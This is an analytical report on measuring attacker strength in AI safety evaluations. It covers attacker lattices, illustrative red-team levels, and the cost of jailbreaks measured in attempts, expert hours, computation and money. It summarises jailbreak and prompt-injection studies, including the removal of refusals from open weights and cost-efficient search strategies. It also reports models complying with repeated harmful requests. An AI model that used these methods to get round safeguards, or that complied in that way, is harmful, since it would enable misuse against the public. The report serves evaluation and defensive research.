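Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, define attacker strength mathematically. OpenClaw is a system in which one or more AI agents can run commands on the user's computer. The researchers describe an attacker as a vector, or list of numbers,

A = (N, P, S, L, C),

where N is network access, P is the ability to manipulate prompts, S is the ability to plant malicious add-ons, L is the level of privilege on the local machine, and C is the ability to obtain credentials such as passwords. Each number lies between 0 and 1. An earlier version in the same paper has only the first four.

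One attacker dominates another if they are at least equal on every dimension:

A₁ ⪯ A₂ if and only if a₁ᵢ ≤ a₂ᵢ for every dimension i.

The same definition works for the five dimensions of attackers on a hosted model. With invented scores for manipulation skill, domain expertise, knowledge of the defence, access and persistence, the two test cases might look like this:

biologist = (0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6)

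jailbreaker = (0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6).

The biologist and the jailbreaker are each ahead on one dimension, so neither dominates the other and they are incomparable. Jamshidi and colleagues call the arrangement a "capability lattice". In a lattice, any two attackers have a weakest attacker who dominates both, found by taking the higher score on each dimension. Here that attacker is (0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6), or roughly the biologist and the jailbreaker working together. An evaluator worried about both can test the pair.

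Most attackers in a detailed scheme are incomparable. Zhang's taxonomy has five attributes with five tiers each and one with four, which gives 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 possible profiles. For two profiles drawn at random, the chance that the first is no higher than the second is 15/25 on a five-tier attribute and 10/16 on the four-tier one. The chance that this holds for all six is

0.6⁵ × 0.625 ≈ 0.049.

Only about 10% of random pairs of profiles are comparable, counting pairs where either profile is the stronger one. The share is probably higher among real attackers, because money, skill and organisation tend to go together.

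A single ladder of levels has to put these attackers in order somehow. One way is to add up the scores with weights:

‖A‖ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ.

With positive weights, an attacker never ranks below someone they dominate, but the order of incomparable attackers depends on the weights. On the first two dimensions alone, a weight of 0.7 on domain expertise and 0.3 on manipulation skill gives the biologist a score of 0.66 and the jailbreaker 0.34. Swapping the weights reverses the result. Jamshidi and colleagues fix their weights before the experiment, which prevents anyone from choosing them to suit the results but doesn't make them correct.

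The other way is to choose a path on which each attacker dominates the one before. This avoids weights but leaves out nearly all attacker profiles. Even the longest possible path through Zhang's taxonomy contains only 24 of the 12,500 profiles.

A path can still give some information about attackers who aren't on it. If an attacker dominates Level 2 and is dominated by Level 4, the attacker's true success rate should lie between the true rates for those levels, assuming that a stronger attacker always does at least as well.

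### Testing that assumption

Jamshidi and colleagues explicitly assume that a weakness open to one attacker is also open to any attacker who dominates the first. This follows if extra capability only adds options, because the stronger attacker can always copy what the weaker one did.

Their measurements provide little evidence either way. They compared attackers' weighted scores with "privilege drift" (how much unauthorised power over the system the attack gained). The correlation was 0.235 across nine data points, which is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one (95% interval roughly −0.5 to 0.8). The scores were more clearly related to failures of OpenClaw's internal security checks, explaining 42% of the variation.

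Neither analysis tests the assumption directly. A higher weighted score doesn't mean that one attacker dominates another, and an average can rise even if particular weaknesses close. Jamshidi and colleagues also fixed their attack scenarios in advance, so a stronger attacker couldn't look for the best way to use their extra abilities. A better test would raise one capability at a time and check whether every attack that worked before still works.

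Russinovich's defence looks like a counterexample to the idea that attackers with more access get better answers. In the seven models where it met its targets, 51–90% of the answers to new hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw after someone had removed the refusals. The defence has no effect on ordinary jailbreaks of the unaltered model. Someone with enough access to edit the weights may therefore get worse answers than someone who only writes prompts.

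The assumption still holds, because anyone with the weights can also run the unaltered model and try to jailbreak it. But they have to know that jailbreaking would work better, and there is no sign that the flawed answers are flawed. Testers can make the same mistake if they use only the most advanced attack available at each level. This had already happened with image classifiers, when a badly designed attack with full access did worse than an attack with much less access.

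Access can also come with conditions. For example, a provider might offer fine-tuning only to customers who prove their identity. Those customers would have more access but less anonymity, so they might avoid an attack that an anonymous user would try. They dominate the anonymous user only if the definition leaves out anonymity.

The assumption is therefore reasonable for attackers who can choose freely among their options, as long as the definition includes everything that affects those options. Under this assumption, tests at each level should include the attacks from the levels below.

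### Levels that evaluators already use

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers into levels for AI systems that search the web and write reports with citations. It lists the levels "from weakest to strongest" and counts how many of 34 earlier studies considered each one, with some studies considering more than one.

| Level | What the attacker can do | Studies |
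|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing; the system fails on its own | 1 |
| C1 | Publish web pages | 23 |
| C2 | Edit existing pages that belong to others, such as forums | 3 |
| C3 | Insert entries into search results | 2 |
| C4 | Submit requests to the agent | 5 |
| C5 | Observe the agent's searches or network traffic | 2 |
| C6 | Control suppliers, such as the search service | 0 |

This scheme is more useful as a list of positions from which someone can attack than as a ladder, because its levels don't meet the definition of dominance. Someone at C5 can only watch, so they can't do what attackers at C1 to C4 do. C4 is easier to reach than C3, since anyone with an account can submit requests. The attackers also have different goals. An observer may want to learn a company's research plans, while a malicious user may want a harmful report, so a single success rate can't cover both.

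Luo and colleagues' review shows that an attacker's position can matter more than their effort. One attack changed about 13 words on a single page that agents often retrieved. Agents then retrieved the edited page in 57–76% of runs and cited it in 38–51% of reports. Luo and colleagues conclude that editing one such page works better than publishing many new ones.

Technique also matters. Luo and colleagues compared several attacks with the same budget across 3,520 simulated research sessions. Ordinary prompt injection and attempts to optimise pages for AI search had almost no effect. A third attack gave the agent no instructions, but introduced a made-up measure of quality for comparing products. The attacker's product then became the top recommendation in 16–28% of reports. Luo and colleagues also ask researchers to state both the attacker's level and what the attacker knows, because success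 rates are otherwise not comparable.

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) present a framework that covers attackers ranging from small extremist cells to states. They argue that earlier tests concentrated on sophisticated threats. A state might ask a model about new techniques or industrial production, while a small cell would ask more basic questions about obtaining and producing an agent. They consider the low-skill group critical because it is more likely to attempt an attack, has more to gain from a model's help and can still do substantial harm.

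To represent both ends of the range, the researchers asked seven experts and eight non-experts to write questions that an attacker might ask. At least one expert worked on each of 117 tasks. The group wrote 2,991 questions, and the researchers kept 1,361 after removing duplicates and questions that were too general or easy to answer without AI. The published breakdown sorts these questions by attack stage rather than attacker type, so it doesn't give a separate score for each level. The non-experts were graduate students or people of similar ability, including some who study terrorism, and may have asked better questions than a real novice would.

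Ackerman and colleagues also point out that a low-skill attacker may ask the same questions as a harmless beginner, so safeguards that refuse those questions would also block many legitimate users.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington policy research organisation CSIS, explains why the same model creates different risks depending on who uses it. It compares a harmful outcome to a high gate, and an actor's money, expertise, equipment and other resources to the rungs of a ladder for climbing it. AI can add some missing rungs. Expert advice may not be enough for a novice who lacks a laboratory, but it may be all that a state programme still needs. For nuclear weapons, a model can't supply an ordinary person with enriched uranium, but it might help a state that already has scientists and civilian reactors.

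The biological evidence that CSIS cites fits this account. In one study, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts using only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure. CSIS recommends that official tests compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model.

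*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes a similar recommendation. It notes that states may gain relatively less from a model because they are already capable, but that a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state has specialists and advanced facilities.

Relative benefit can therefore fall as domain expertise rises, but the chance of getting past a safeguard should not fall. A biologist may be better than a novice at extracting the answer but need it less. An attack success rate measures only how often attackers extract the answer, so evaluators need to measure the benefit separately, using the comparison that CSIS recommends.

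### Attackers who have the weights

The developer of a hosted model can filter messages, suspend accounts and repair weaknesses. Once an attacker has downloaded the weights, the developer can't do any of this for that copy. The only remaining safeguards are in the model itself, which the attacker can change.

Removing refusals from an open-weight model can require very little skill. Russinovich describes "abliteration", which does this by editing the weights and takes minutes on consumer hardware. People publish abliterated versions of nearly every popular open-weight model within days of its release, so a novice can download one without knowing how to jailbreak or edit a model. If an open-weight model lacks a defence like Russinovich's, attackers at the lower levels may therefore get results close to those of a skilled jailbreaker.

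In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) account for access by multiplying harm by an exposure factor when they calculate expected harm. The factor is 1 for a public API and lower for restricted access. It can be more than 1 for open weights, because attackers can copy the model, fine-tune it, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools. These values are illustrative assumptions. In its simplest form, the calculation applies the same factor to every attacker, although a novice who can't jailbreak a hosted model may gain much more from open weights than an expert who can.

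At the top level, evaluators have to assume that the attacker can remove the model's refusals, and must then ask what the model could do without them. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* took this approach in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Acting as an attacker with access to the weights, the researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they gave the model a web browser and used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in a coding environment.

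They then compared the result with other models. It did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that was below the "High" risk threshold for both domains in OpenAI's safety policy. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available to the public, but it didn't substantially advance them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

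The study showed how to test the strongest kind of access before an irreversible release. Its reassuring result applied only to that model and the alternatives at the time, and the open-weight models of late 2026 are far more capable. OpenAI's "worst case" also depended on what its own researchers could achieve, so another team might have got more out of the model. Zhang puts the cost of large-scale malicious fine-tuning at $1 million to $10 million, far beyond the means of someone who downloads an abliterated copy. Evaluators of open-weight models may therefore need separate levels for these two attackers, even though both have the weights.

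Others have since tested or recommended similar attacks:

- *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined biology models whose developers had left dangerous data out of the training. Fine-tuning could restore some of the missing capabilities. Even without fine-tuning, the researchers could use the internal signals of one model, Evo 2, to predict how harmful a virus would be about as well as with a model trained without the filtering.
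- *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats worst-case tests with malicious fine-tuning as a necessary step before releasing weights. It adds other changes that attackers could make, such as merging the model with another or training a new model on its answers, and finds that current safeguards typically fail across this range.
- *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial at the other end of the scale. Before releasing the model Beam, its developers tested whether it helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did.

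OpenAI and Beam's developers each compared a new model with existing ones to estimate the additional risk of releasing it. This comparison is useful for a single release decision, but each release raises the baseline for the next. A series of models could each pass by adding only a little risk, even if the total increase is large.

### An illustrative ladder for a hosted chat model

The five levels below are invented to show how precise a definition needs to be. They are not an existing standard, and the numbers are only illustrative. Each level matches or exceeds the previous one in every respect. Attackers cannot access the model's weights at any level, so the levels don't cover weight theft.

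Evaluators first measure each recruit's manipulation skill with a practice test. Each recruit gets two hours to achieve ten harmful practice goals on the same older model. Evaluators exclude people who achieve two or three goals to keep the skill groups distinct.

| Level (illustrative) | Practice goals achieved | Knowledge of the safeguards | Access | Budget for each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Casual user | 0–1 | Only what the chat window shows | One free chat account | 2 hours, 100 messages, no money |
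| 2. Copier | 0–1 | Also a folder of 50 public jailbreaks | One paid chat account | 10 hours, 1,000 messages, $50 |
| 3. Skilled amateur | 4–7 | Also everything the developer has published | Also the API with control of the system message; 3 accounts | 40 hours, 10,000 messages, $1,000 |
| 4. Professional | 8–10 | Also a written summary of each safeguard | Also fine-tuning, if the public can buy it; 10 accounts | 160 hours, 100,000 messages, $20,000 |
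| 5. Specialist team | Four people, 8–10 each | Also the full design, and which safeguard blocked each attempt | As Level 4; 50 accounts | 1,600 hours in total, 1 million messages, $200,000 |

The budget covers accounts, software and computing, but not wages. Attackers at Levels 1 and 2 are equally skilled, so any difference between the two levels comes from the public jailbreaks, the paid account and the larger budget.

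Variants A and B of a level differ in domain expertise. In variant A, the testers have studied the subject only at school. In variant B, equally skilled jailbreakers work with a specialist who has a PhD in the subject and three years of practical experience, but no experience of jailbreaking. The specialist can suggest questions and check answers, and their time doesn't count towards the budget. The biologist from the earlier example is close to Level 2B, and the jailbreaker is close to Level 4A. These two levels can't be ranked against each other, so the evaluator reports both results.

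Zhang suggests that evaluators who can't recruit specialists give testers prepared material covering what the attacker would already know. This is cheaper, but a tester using the material may still miss an error that a specialist would notice.

Two teams also need the same rules:

- Every run uses the same 40 technical goals from one domain. The testers see them only when the run begins.
- The evaluators fix the folder of jailbreaks on the first day, and the developer doesn't change the model or its safeguards until the last run ends.
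- If the developer suspends an account, it still counts towards the limit.
- Testers submit one answer for each goal, without feedback from the graders. The goal counts as achieved only if specialist graders find the answer correct and usable.
- The graders also record whether the model gave any harmful answer to each goal. This separates testers who never got past the safeguards from those who did but chose a wrong answer.
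- Each level has three independent runs with different people. A goal counts for a level if any run at that level, or at a level it dominates, achieved it. The evaluators also publish the result of each run.

Running all five levels in both variants would take almost 11,000 hours of testers' time, nearly 90% of it at Level 5. An evaluator without that many hours available could stop at Level 4, but would then have no result for well-funded teams.

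Some attackers would still fall between the levels. For example, someone might have no jailbreaking skill and only Level 2's knowledge and access, but spend 300 hours trying variations on public jailbreaks. They dominate Level 2, and Level 5 dominates them, but they are incomparable with Levels 3 and 4, whose testers have more skill and less time. The ladder therefore only bounds their true success rate between the true rates for Levels 2 and 5. If those were 10% and 90%, the range would be too wide to be useful, and an evaluator concerned about patient amateurs would need to test them separately.

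## Measuring attacker effort in attempts, hours and money

Evaluators need to set a budget for each level of attacker. They can measure it in attempts, hours of work, computing power or money, and the choice affects which attackers look strong. A program that sends 10,000 messages overnight uses many attempts but almost no human time, while an expert may spend a day preparing one message.

### Repeated attempts

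The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^k, rises quickly even when the chance p of a single success is small. For p = 1%, it is:

| Attempts (k) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 200 | 86.6% |

If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, an attacker has an even chance of getting past it at least once in 69 independent attempts. It can therefore be weak protection against anyone willing to spend an afternoon repeating the same attack.

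The formula applies to one goal with a fixed p. Evaluators usually know only the average success rate over many goals, and some goals are much harder than others. Here are three invented systems, each with an average success rate of 1% per attempt:

| Invented system | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 1% chance | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 86.6% |
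| Half the goals have a 2% chance, half have none | 1.0% | 9.1% | 43.4% | 49.1% |
| One goal in 20 has a 20% chance, the rest have none | 1.0% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The figures are the expected shares of goals that the attacker achieves. All three systems look the same after one attempt, but after 200 attempts the attacker has achieved most of the goals against the first system and only a twentieth of them against the third.

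If p̄ is the average chance per attempt over all goals, and attempts at each goal are independent, the expected share lies between two limits:

p̄ ≤ share of goals achieved within k attempts ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^k.

The upper limit applies when every goal is equally hard, and the lower limit applies when the attacker achieves some goals on the first attempt and never achieves the others. An evaluator who wants to know what 200 attempts would achieve has to make all 200, or at least estimate the success rate for each goal separately.

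*Escaping Alignment* (2026) derives the same kind of inequality for different versions of a single harmful prompt. Some versions work more often than others, so repeating one version succeeds less often than the simple formula predicts from the average success rate. If every attempt costs the same, the attacker does best by using a new version each time. But repeating a version can be cheaper, because the model has already processed the text. In the paper's fitted example, the best plan is to generate about four answers per version when processing a new version costs as much as generating an answer, and about nine when it costs four times as much.

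Best-of-N attacks rely on this kind of repeated sampling. According to *Fair ASR* (2026), the 2024 paper *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* showed that trying more variants of a prompt can substantially raise the success rate. *Fair ASR* also finds that many comparisons of jailbreak methods keep each method's original search settings, so one method may get far more attempts than another.

Repeating a harmful request can help an attacker even without a jailbreak. In tests for FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues sent each of their 360 harmful requests ten times in its original form. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the 180 technical requests, seven of them radiological or nuclear. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each complied with one, and Claude Fable 5 with none. All four models refused the other 180 requests, which were openly harmful, every time.

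Attempts stop being independent when the attacker learns from failures. Later attempts are then more likely to succeed, so the formula's estimate can be too low. The estimate can also be too high, for example if the provider notices the failed attempts and suspends the account.

### One attempt or two hundred

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public red-teaming contests, publishes scores for the chance of breaking a model's safeguards in a single attempt. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put this chance for GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse. The figures for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%.

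These scores are useful for comparing models against the same attacks, but they are little help in predicting how often a persistent attacker would succeed. If the average success rate is 1.4% per attempt, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts at each goal could achieve anywhere from 1.4% to 94% of the goals.

Gray Swan also has an automated attacker, Shade, that makes up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Shade learned from various red-teaming strategies, including attacks that people used in Gray Swan's contests. Reflection hired Gray Swan to run Shade against its model Beam before release. Each user message counted as one attempt, and Shade could spread its messages over several conversations. For biology and chemistry, an answer counted as a success only if it earned more than 70% of the points on a detailed marking scheme.

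The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. Shade broke fewer than half of the scenarios in biology and chemistry but most of those in cyber, influence operations, general harmful content and prompt injection, even though attempts rarely succeeded in any of these domains. A low success rate per attempt therefore did not show that a domain was well protected.

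The attack success rate per attempt also depends on how the attacker searches. Shade explores many unpromising approaches by design, which lowers the rate without making the model safer. Reflection sensibly uses the rate per attempt to measure how often attacks work, and the rate per scenario to judge whether a determined attacker can get through.

Reflection also ran a much weaker prompt injection test, planting one fixed message in the material Beam read. The message succeeded in 3.1% of 949 runs when Beam had no added defence, and in 0.3% when Beam had instructions to ignore such messages. Shade's scenarios were different, so persistence alone doesn't explain the gap between the two tests. Still, a customer who saw only the 3.1% figure would not have expected Shade to break most of its scenarios.

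Differences between attackers can make an average success rate as misleading as differences between goals can. In Gray Swan's contest of November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% broke a model's safeguards. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded even once. If everyone had a 2.8% chance per message, someone who sent 100 messages would have only a 6% chance of failing every time. The other three-quarters must have given up early, been much less skilled than the average suggests, or both.

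### Expert hours

Counting attempts leaves out the work between them. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) instead measures how long an expert red-teamer needs to find a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak must extract forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give it. The institute does not state a minimum share of requests on which the jailbreak must work, like FAR.AI's 75%.

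AISI compared two systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the later one. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

That is roughly a fortyfold increase, but search times depend partly on luck. Suppose each figure comes from one search, and a search is equally likely to succeed in any minute. If two systems were equally hard to break, the probability that one search would take at least r times as long as the other is

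2 / (1 + r).

For 10 minutes and seven hours, r is 42, and the probability of a difference this large arising by chance is about 5%. The improvement is therefore probably real, especially since the public attack that worked on the earlier system was no longer enough. A tenfold difference would be weaker evidence, because it would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) gives the same times but calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". In other comparisons, breaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. The seven-hour figure is therefore a result for one system in one of the most heavily defended domains.

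In 2026, AISI developed a universal jailbreak against GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-5.6, reports that AISI developed universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those attacks before release, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

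These results show that a few hours of expert work could still break a leading model's safeguards in 2026. They concern a different domain, so they can't extend the comparison from 10 minutes to seven hours.

The amount an expert can do in an hour also varies. Davies observes that the institute's attackers developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders improved. If the same team becomes twice as productive, a safeguard that once lasted seven hours will last three and a half without getting any worse. Tools cause a similar problem because an expert may spend ten minutes starting a program that then runs all night.

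A red team that fails within its time limit shows only that the system held out for that long against that team.

### Computing power

Cryptographers describe the strength of a system by its work factor, the amount of computation needed to break it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply this idea to jailbreaks. They count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs when it runs a model. Processing L tokens (pieces of text) with a model that has N parameters takes roughly

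2 × N × L operations.

The computation for each step of an attack is the total number of operations used by the target model, the model that judges its answer and, where there is one, the model that writes the attack. This total varies greatly between attacks. Choosing a ready-made template takes almost no computation beyond running the target and the judge. Rewriting the prompt after each failure, as PAIR does, adds a call to an attacking model. Searching with gradients requires access to the weights, and each step tests 128 small changes to the prompt before keeping the best one.

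They then define two quantities for an attack with a limit of λ steps:

R(λ) = share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeds within λ steps

C(λ) = average computation spent per request within those steps.

Their main measure is the smallest C(λ) at which R(λ) reaches 50%. If the attack never reaches 50%, they record this value as infinite. C(λ) is an average that includes requests on which the attack failed, so the computation per successful request can be up to twice as high.

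The study covers ten small open-weight models and allows each attack up to ten steps. The table gives results for four of the models on the HarmBench requests, in trillions of operations. The percentages in brackets are the shares of requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Model | Templates | Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 20.0 (99%) |
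| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 (94%) | 38.9 (97%) | 399.7 (73%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21.2 (86%) | 31.3 (98%) | Never reached 50% (36%) |
| The same Qwen3 model with extra safety training | 24.5 (83%) | 44.8 (75%) | 189.0 (67%) |

On the larger Qwen2.5 model, rewriting and templates had almost the same final success rate, but rewriting needed 70% more computation to succeed on half of the requests. An attacker paying for computation would have good reason to start with templates.

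The results for Qwen3 also show why developers should test with more than one attack. Extra safety training made template attacks 16% more expensive and rewriting with PAIR 43% more expensive, but gradient search became more successful. Developers who tested only with PAIR would therefore disagree with those who tested only with gradient search about whether the training had helped.

In another family of models, more training didn't always increase the computation needed for an attack. Templates needed 52.4 trillion operations to succeed on half of the requests after the first stage of fine-tuning, but only 25.7 trillion after the last. Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that the computation needed to break a single model could vary about fivefold between categories of harm.

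Computation is a fair common unit for automated attacks on a model that the attacker runs, but it has several weaknesses. The computation an attack needs rises with the size of the target model, whether or not the safeguards improve. Gradient search needed 20 times as much computation on the larger Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, but the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step took far more computation anyway. The total also includes the judge's computation, which an attacker could avoid by reading the answers. On a hosted model, the provider does most of the computation and the attacker pays what the provider charges.

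Effort is harder to measure when an attacker reuses a jailbreak that someone else found. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that looking one up in a list would count as no computation. Some more sophisticated attacks also start from ready-made text, which hides part of the work behind them. The person who copied a jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro from social media needed 15 minutes, but that figure doesn't show how much work the original author did. Evaluators could reasonably report both the effort of finding a jailbreak and the effort of copying it, since later attackers need only copy it.

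### What FAR.AI paid for a jailbreak

Measuring effort in money can combine the costs of computation, accounts and wages in one figure. FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 is the most detailed attempt to put a price on jailbreaks, but it includes only some of those costs.

Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 techniques. Of these, 23 present the harmful request in a particular way, for example as a gap in a technical document. Another 21 add something to the attack, such as a persona or a false appeal to authority, 17 transform the content, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image, and 6 are scripted follow-up messages. Each attack combined one technique for presenting the request with a selection of the others, including at most one transformation. The random pool and the expert's pool each covered the 23 techniques for presenting the request about evenly.

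Running all 1,500 combinations on all 360 goals and four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts. The team avoided most of them by screening the combinations in three stages, separately for each model and domain.

| Stage | Goals in each domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

If success on each goal is independent of success on the others, a combination with a true success rate of 10% has a 0.5% chance of passing the first stage, while one with a true rate of 75% has a 97% chance. The first stage therefore discards most ineffective attacks after eight attempts and keeps most of the effective ones.

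The two pools differ in size, so the number of universal jailbreaks in each is easier to compare as a rate.

| Model | Random pool (1,000) | Expert's pool (500) | Expert's rate ÷ random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |

The raw counts understate the value of expertise because the expert tried half as many combinations as random search did. The expert still found about six times as many universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 13 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, an attacker would need to try about 16 random combinations to find a universal jailbreak for Grok and 56 for Gemini, compared with 1.3 and 2.2 if the combinations were as good as the expert's.

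The team calculated a price per universal jailbreak by dividing the money it spent on random search by the number it found. The price was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a lower price for Grok, $24, in the cyber domain. The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain. This conflicts with the full results, in which neither pool contained a universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

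These averages depend on the cost of testing each combination as well as on safeguards. Gemini's average cost was 4.8 times Grok's, but working combinations were only 3.5 times rarer. The rest of the difference comes from spending per random combination, which works out at about $5.00 on Gemini and $3.65 on Grok. A provider could therefore look more secure on this measure by raising its prices, and a model can look less secure as prices fall.

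### Estimating the cost of the first success

A real attacker can stop after finding one universal jailbreak. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues estimate the cost to an attacker who takes combinations from the pool in random order, gives each a short screening test, and runs a longer test on those that pass. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is

expected cost = c × [K₁ + s × (K₂ − K₁)] × (n / W) × D.

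The symbols have the following meanings:

- c is the average price of one attempt, based on the length of the messages and the provider's charges.
- K₁ is the number of attempts in the short test, which is 8.
- K₂ is the number in the full test, which is 103.
- s is the average chance that a combination passes the short test.
- n is the number of combinations in the pool.
- W is the sum, over all combinations, of the chance that each one passes both tests.
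- D is a correction for working combinations that closely resemble each other.

The term in square brackets is the average number of attempts per combination, and n / W is the average number of combinations the attacker tries before one passes. The team chose 103 attempts using a standard calculation for distinguishing an 85% success rate from a 75% one.

For example, take an invented pool of 1,000 combinations, with attempts costing one cent each. Suppose 100 combinations are certain to pass the short test, 20 of those are certain to pass the full one, and all 20 are quite different. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination and tries about 1,000 / 20 = 50 combinations. The expected cost is

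$0.01 × 17.5 × 50 × 1 = $8.75.

An attacker who skipped the short test would pay $51.50 for the same result.

To calculate D, the team measures the overlap between each pair of combinations by dividing the number of distinguishing techniques they share by the number that appear in either. D is 1 if ten equally good jailbreaks have nothing in common, and 10 if they are all essentially the same. The team counts ten such similar jailbreaks as one idea because it considers a model with one weakness in ten versions less exposed than a model with ten separate weaknesses.

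That is a reasonable view of the model's overall exposure, but it doesn't follow from the search the formula describes. An attacker drawing at random from the pool would reach the first success just as quickly whether or not the working combinations were similar. The correction makes a model with many near-identical weaknesses look harder to break than it would be for this attacker.

The formula gives these estimates:

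| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

Giving every combination the full test would cost an attacker roughly 5 to 11 times as much wherever jailbreaks exist. The method of calculation also changes which domain looks weakest. Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain to attack by the simple average, but it is the most expensive of the four vulnerable domains by the formula.

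The team varied its assumptions to see how much they mattered. With anywhere from 0 to 30 attempts in the short test, Grok's median cost ranged from $122 to $925, and Gemini's from $285 to about $3,300. Grok was cheaper to break at every setting, so the order of the models is much more reliable than any of the prices.

### When the search finds nothing

If no combination works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. The team instead sets W to 3, because a pool expected to contain three successes would produce none only about 5% of the time. For a pool of 1,000 combinations, an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. The team used this method to calculate a minimum cost of about $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

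The figure is only a rough guide. It is the same for all four models, although their providers charge different prices. It also doesn't change if the attacker skips the short test, even though rejecting a bad combination then takes 103 attempts instead of 8.

The minimum price applies only to an attacker who searches at random with FAR.AI's tools. Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak for the older GPT-5.5, whose cyber safeguards AISI had broken after six hours of work. At an illustrative wage of $200 an hour, that work would cost $1,200. OpenAI updated the safeguards after AISI's test, so FAR.AI may have faced a stronger system, but the comparison still shows why the minimum for random search shouldn't be treated as the minimum for an expert.

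### Two pools as two attacker levels

FAR.AI's two pools come close to testing attacker levels, although that wasn't the aim, because they differ mainly in how skillfully someone chose the combinations. But if the random pool represents a novice, that novice has a professional's tools. The price covers charges for using the models, but not the work of collecting the techniques and building the software. Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without these tools, the figures show only which models are relatively harder to break.

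Random search mostly found the same weak areas as the expert. The team ranked the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by average success rate, once for each pool, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93. This suggests that evaluators can use a cheap test to find a vulnerable system's weakest areas before paying an expert to examine them.

Ten pairs from two models aren't enough to establish a general rule. Treating the pairs as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 0.98, but pairs from the same model are not really independent. Both pools also used the same techniques, which makes agreement more likely. An expert who could invent new techniques might have found weaknesses that random search couldn't reach.

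Random search and the expert agreed on the order of the models but not on the size of the risk. Only 1.8% of the combinations from random search worked on Gemini, which made it look fairly hard to break, but nearly half of the expert's combinations worked. An organisation choosing between Grok and Gemini could learn a good deal from the cheap random search, but one deciding whether Gemini was safe enough to use would need the expert's result.

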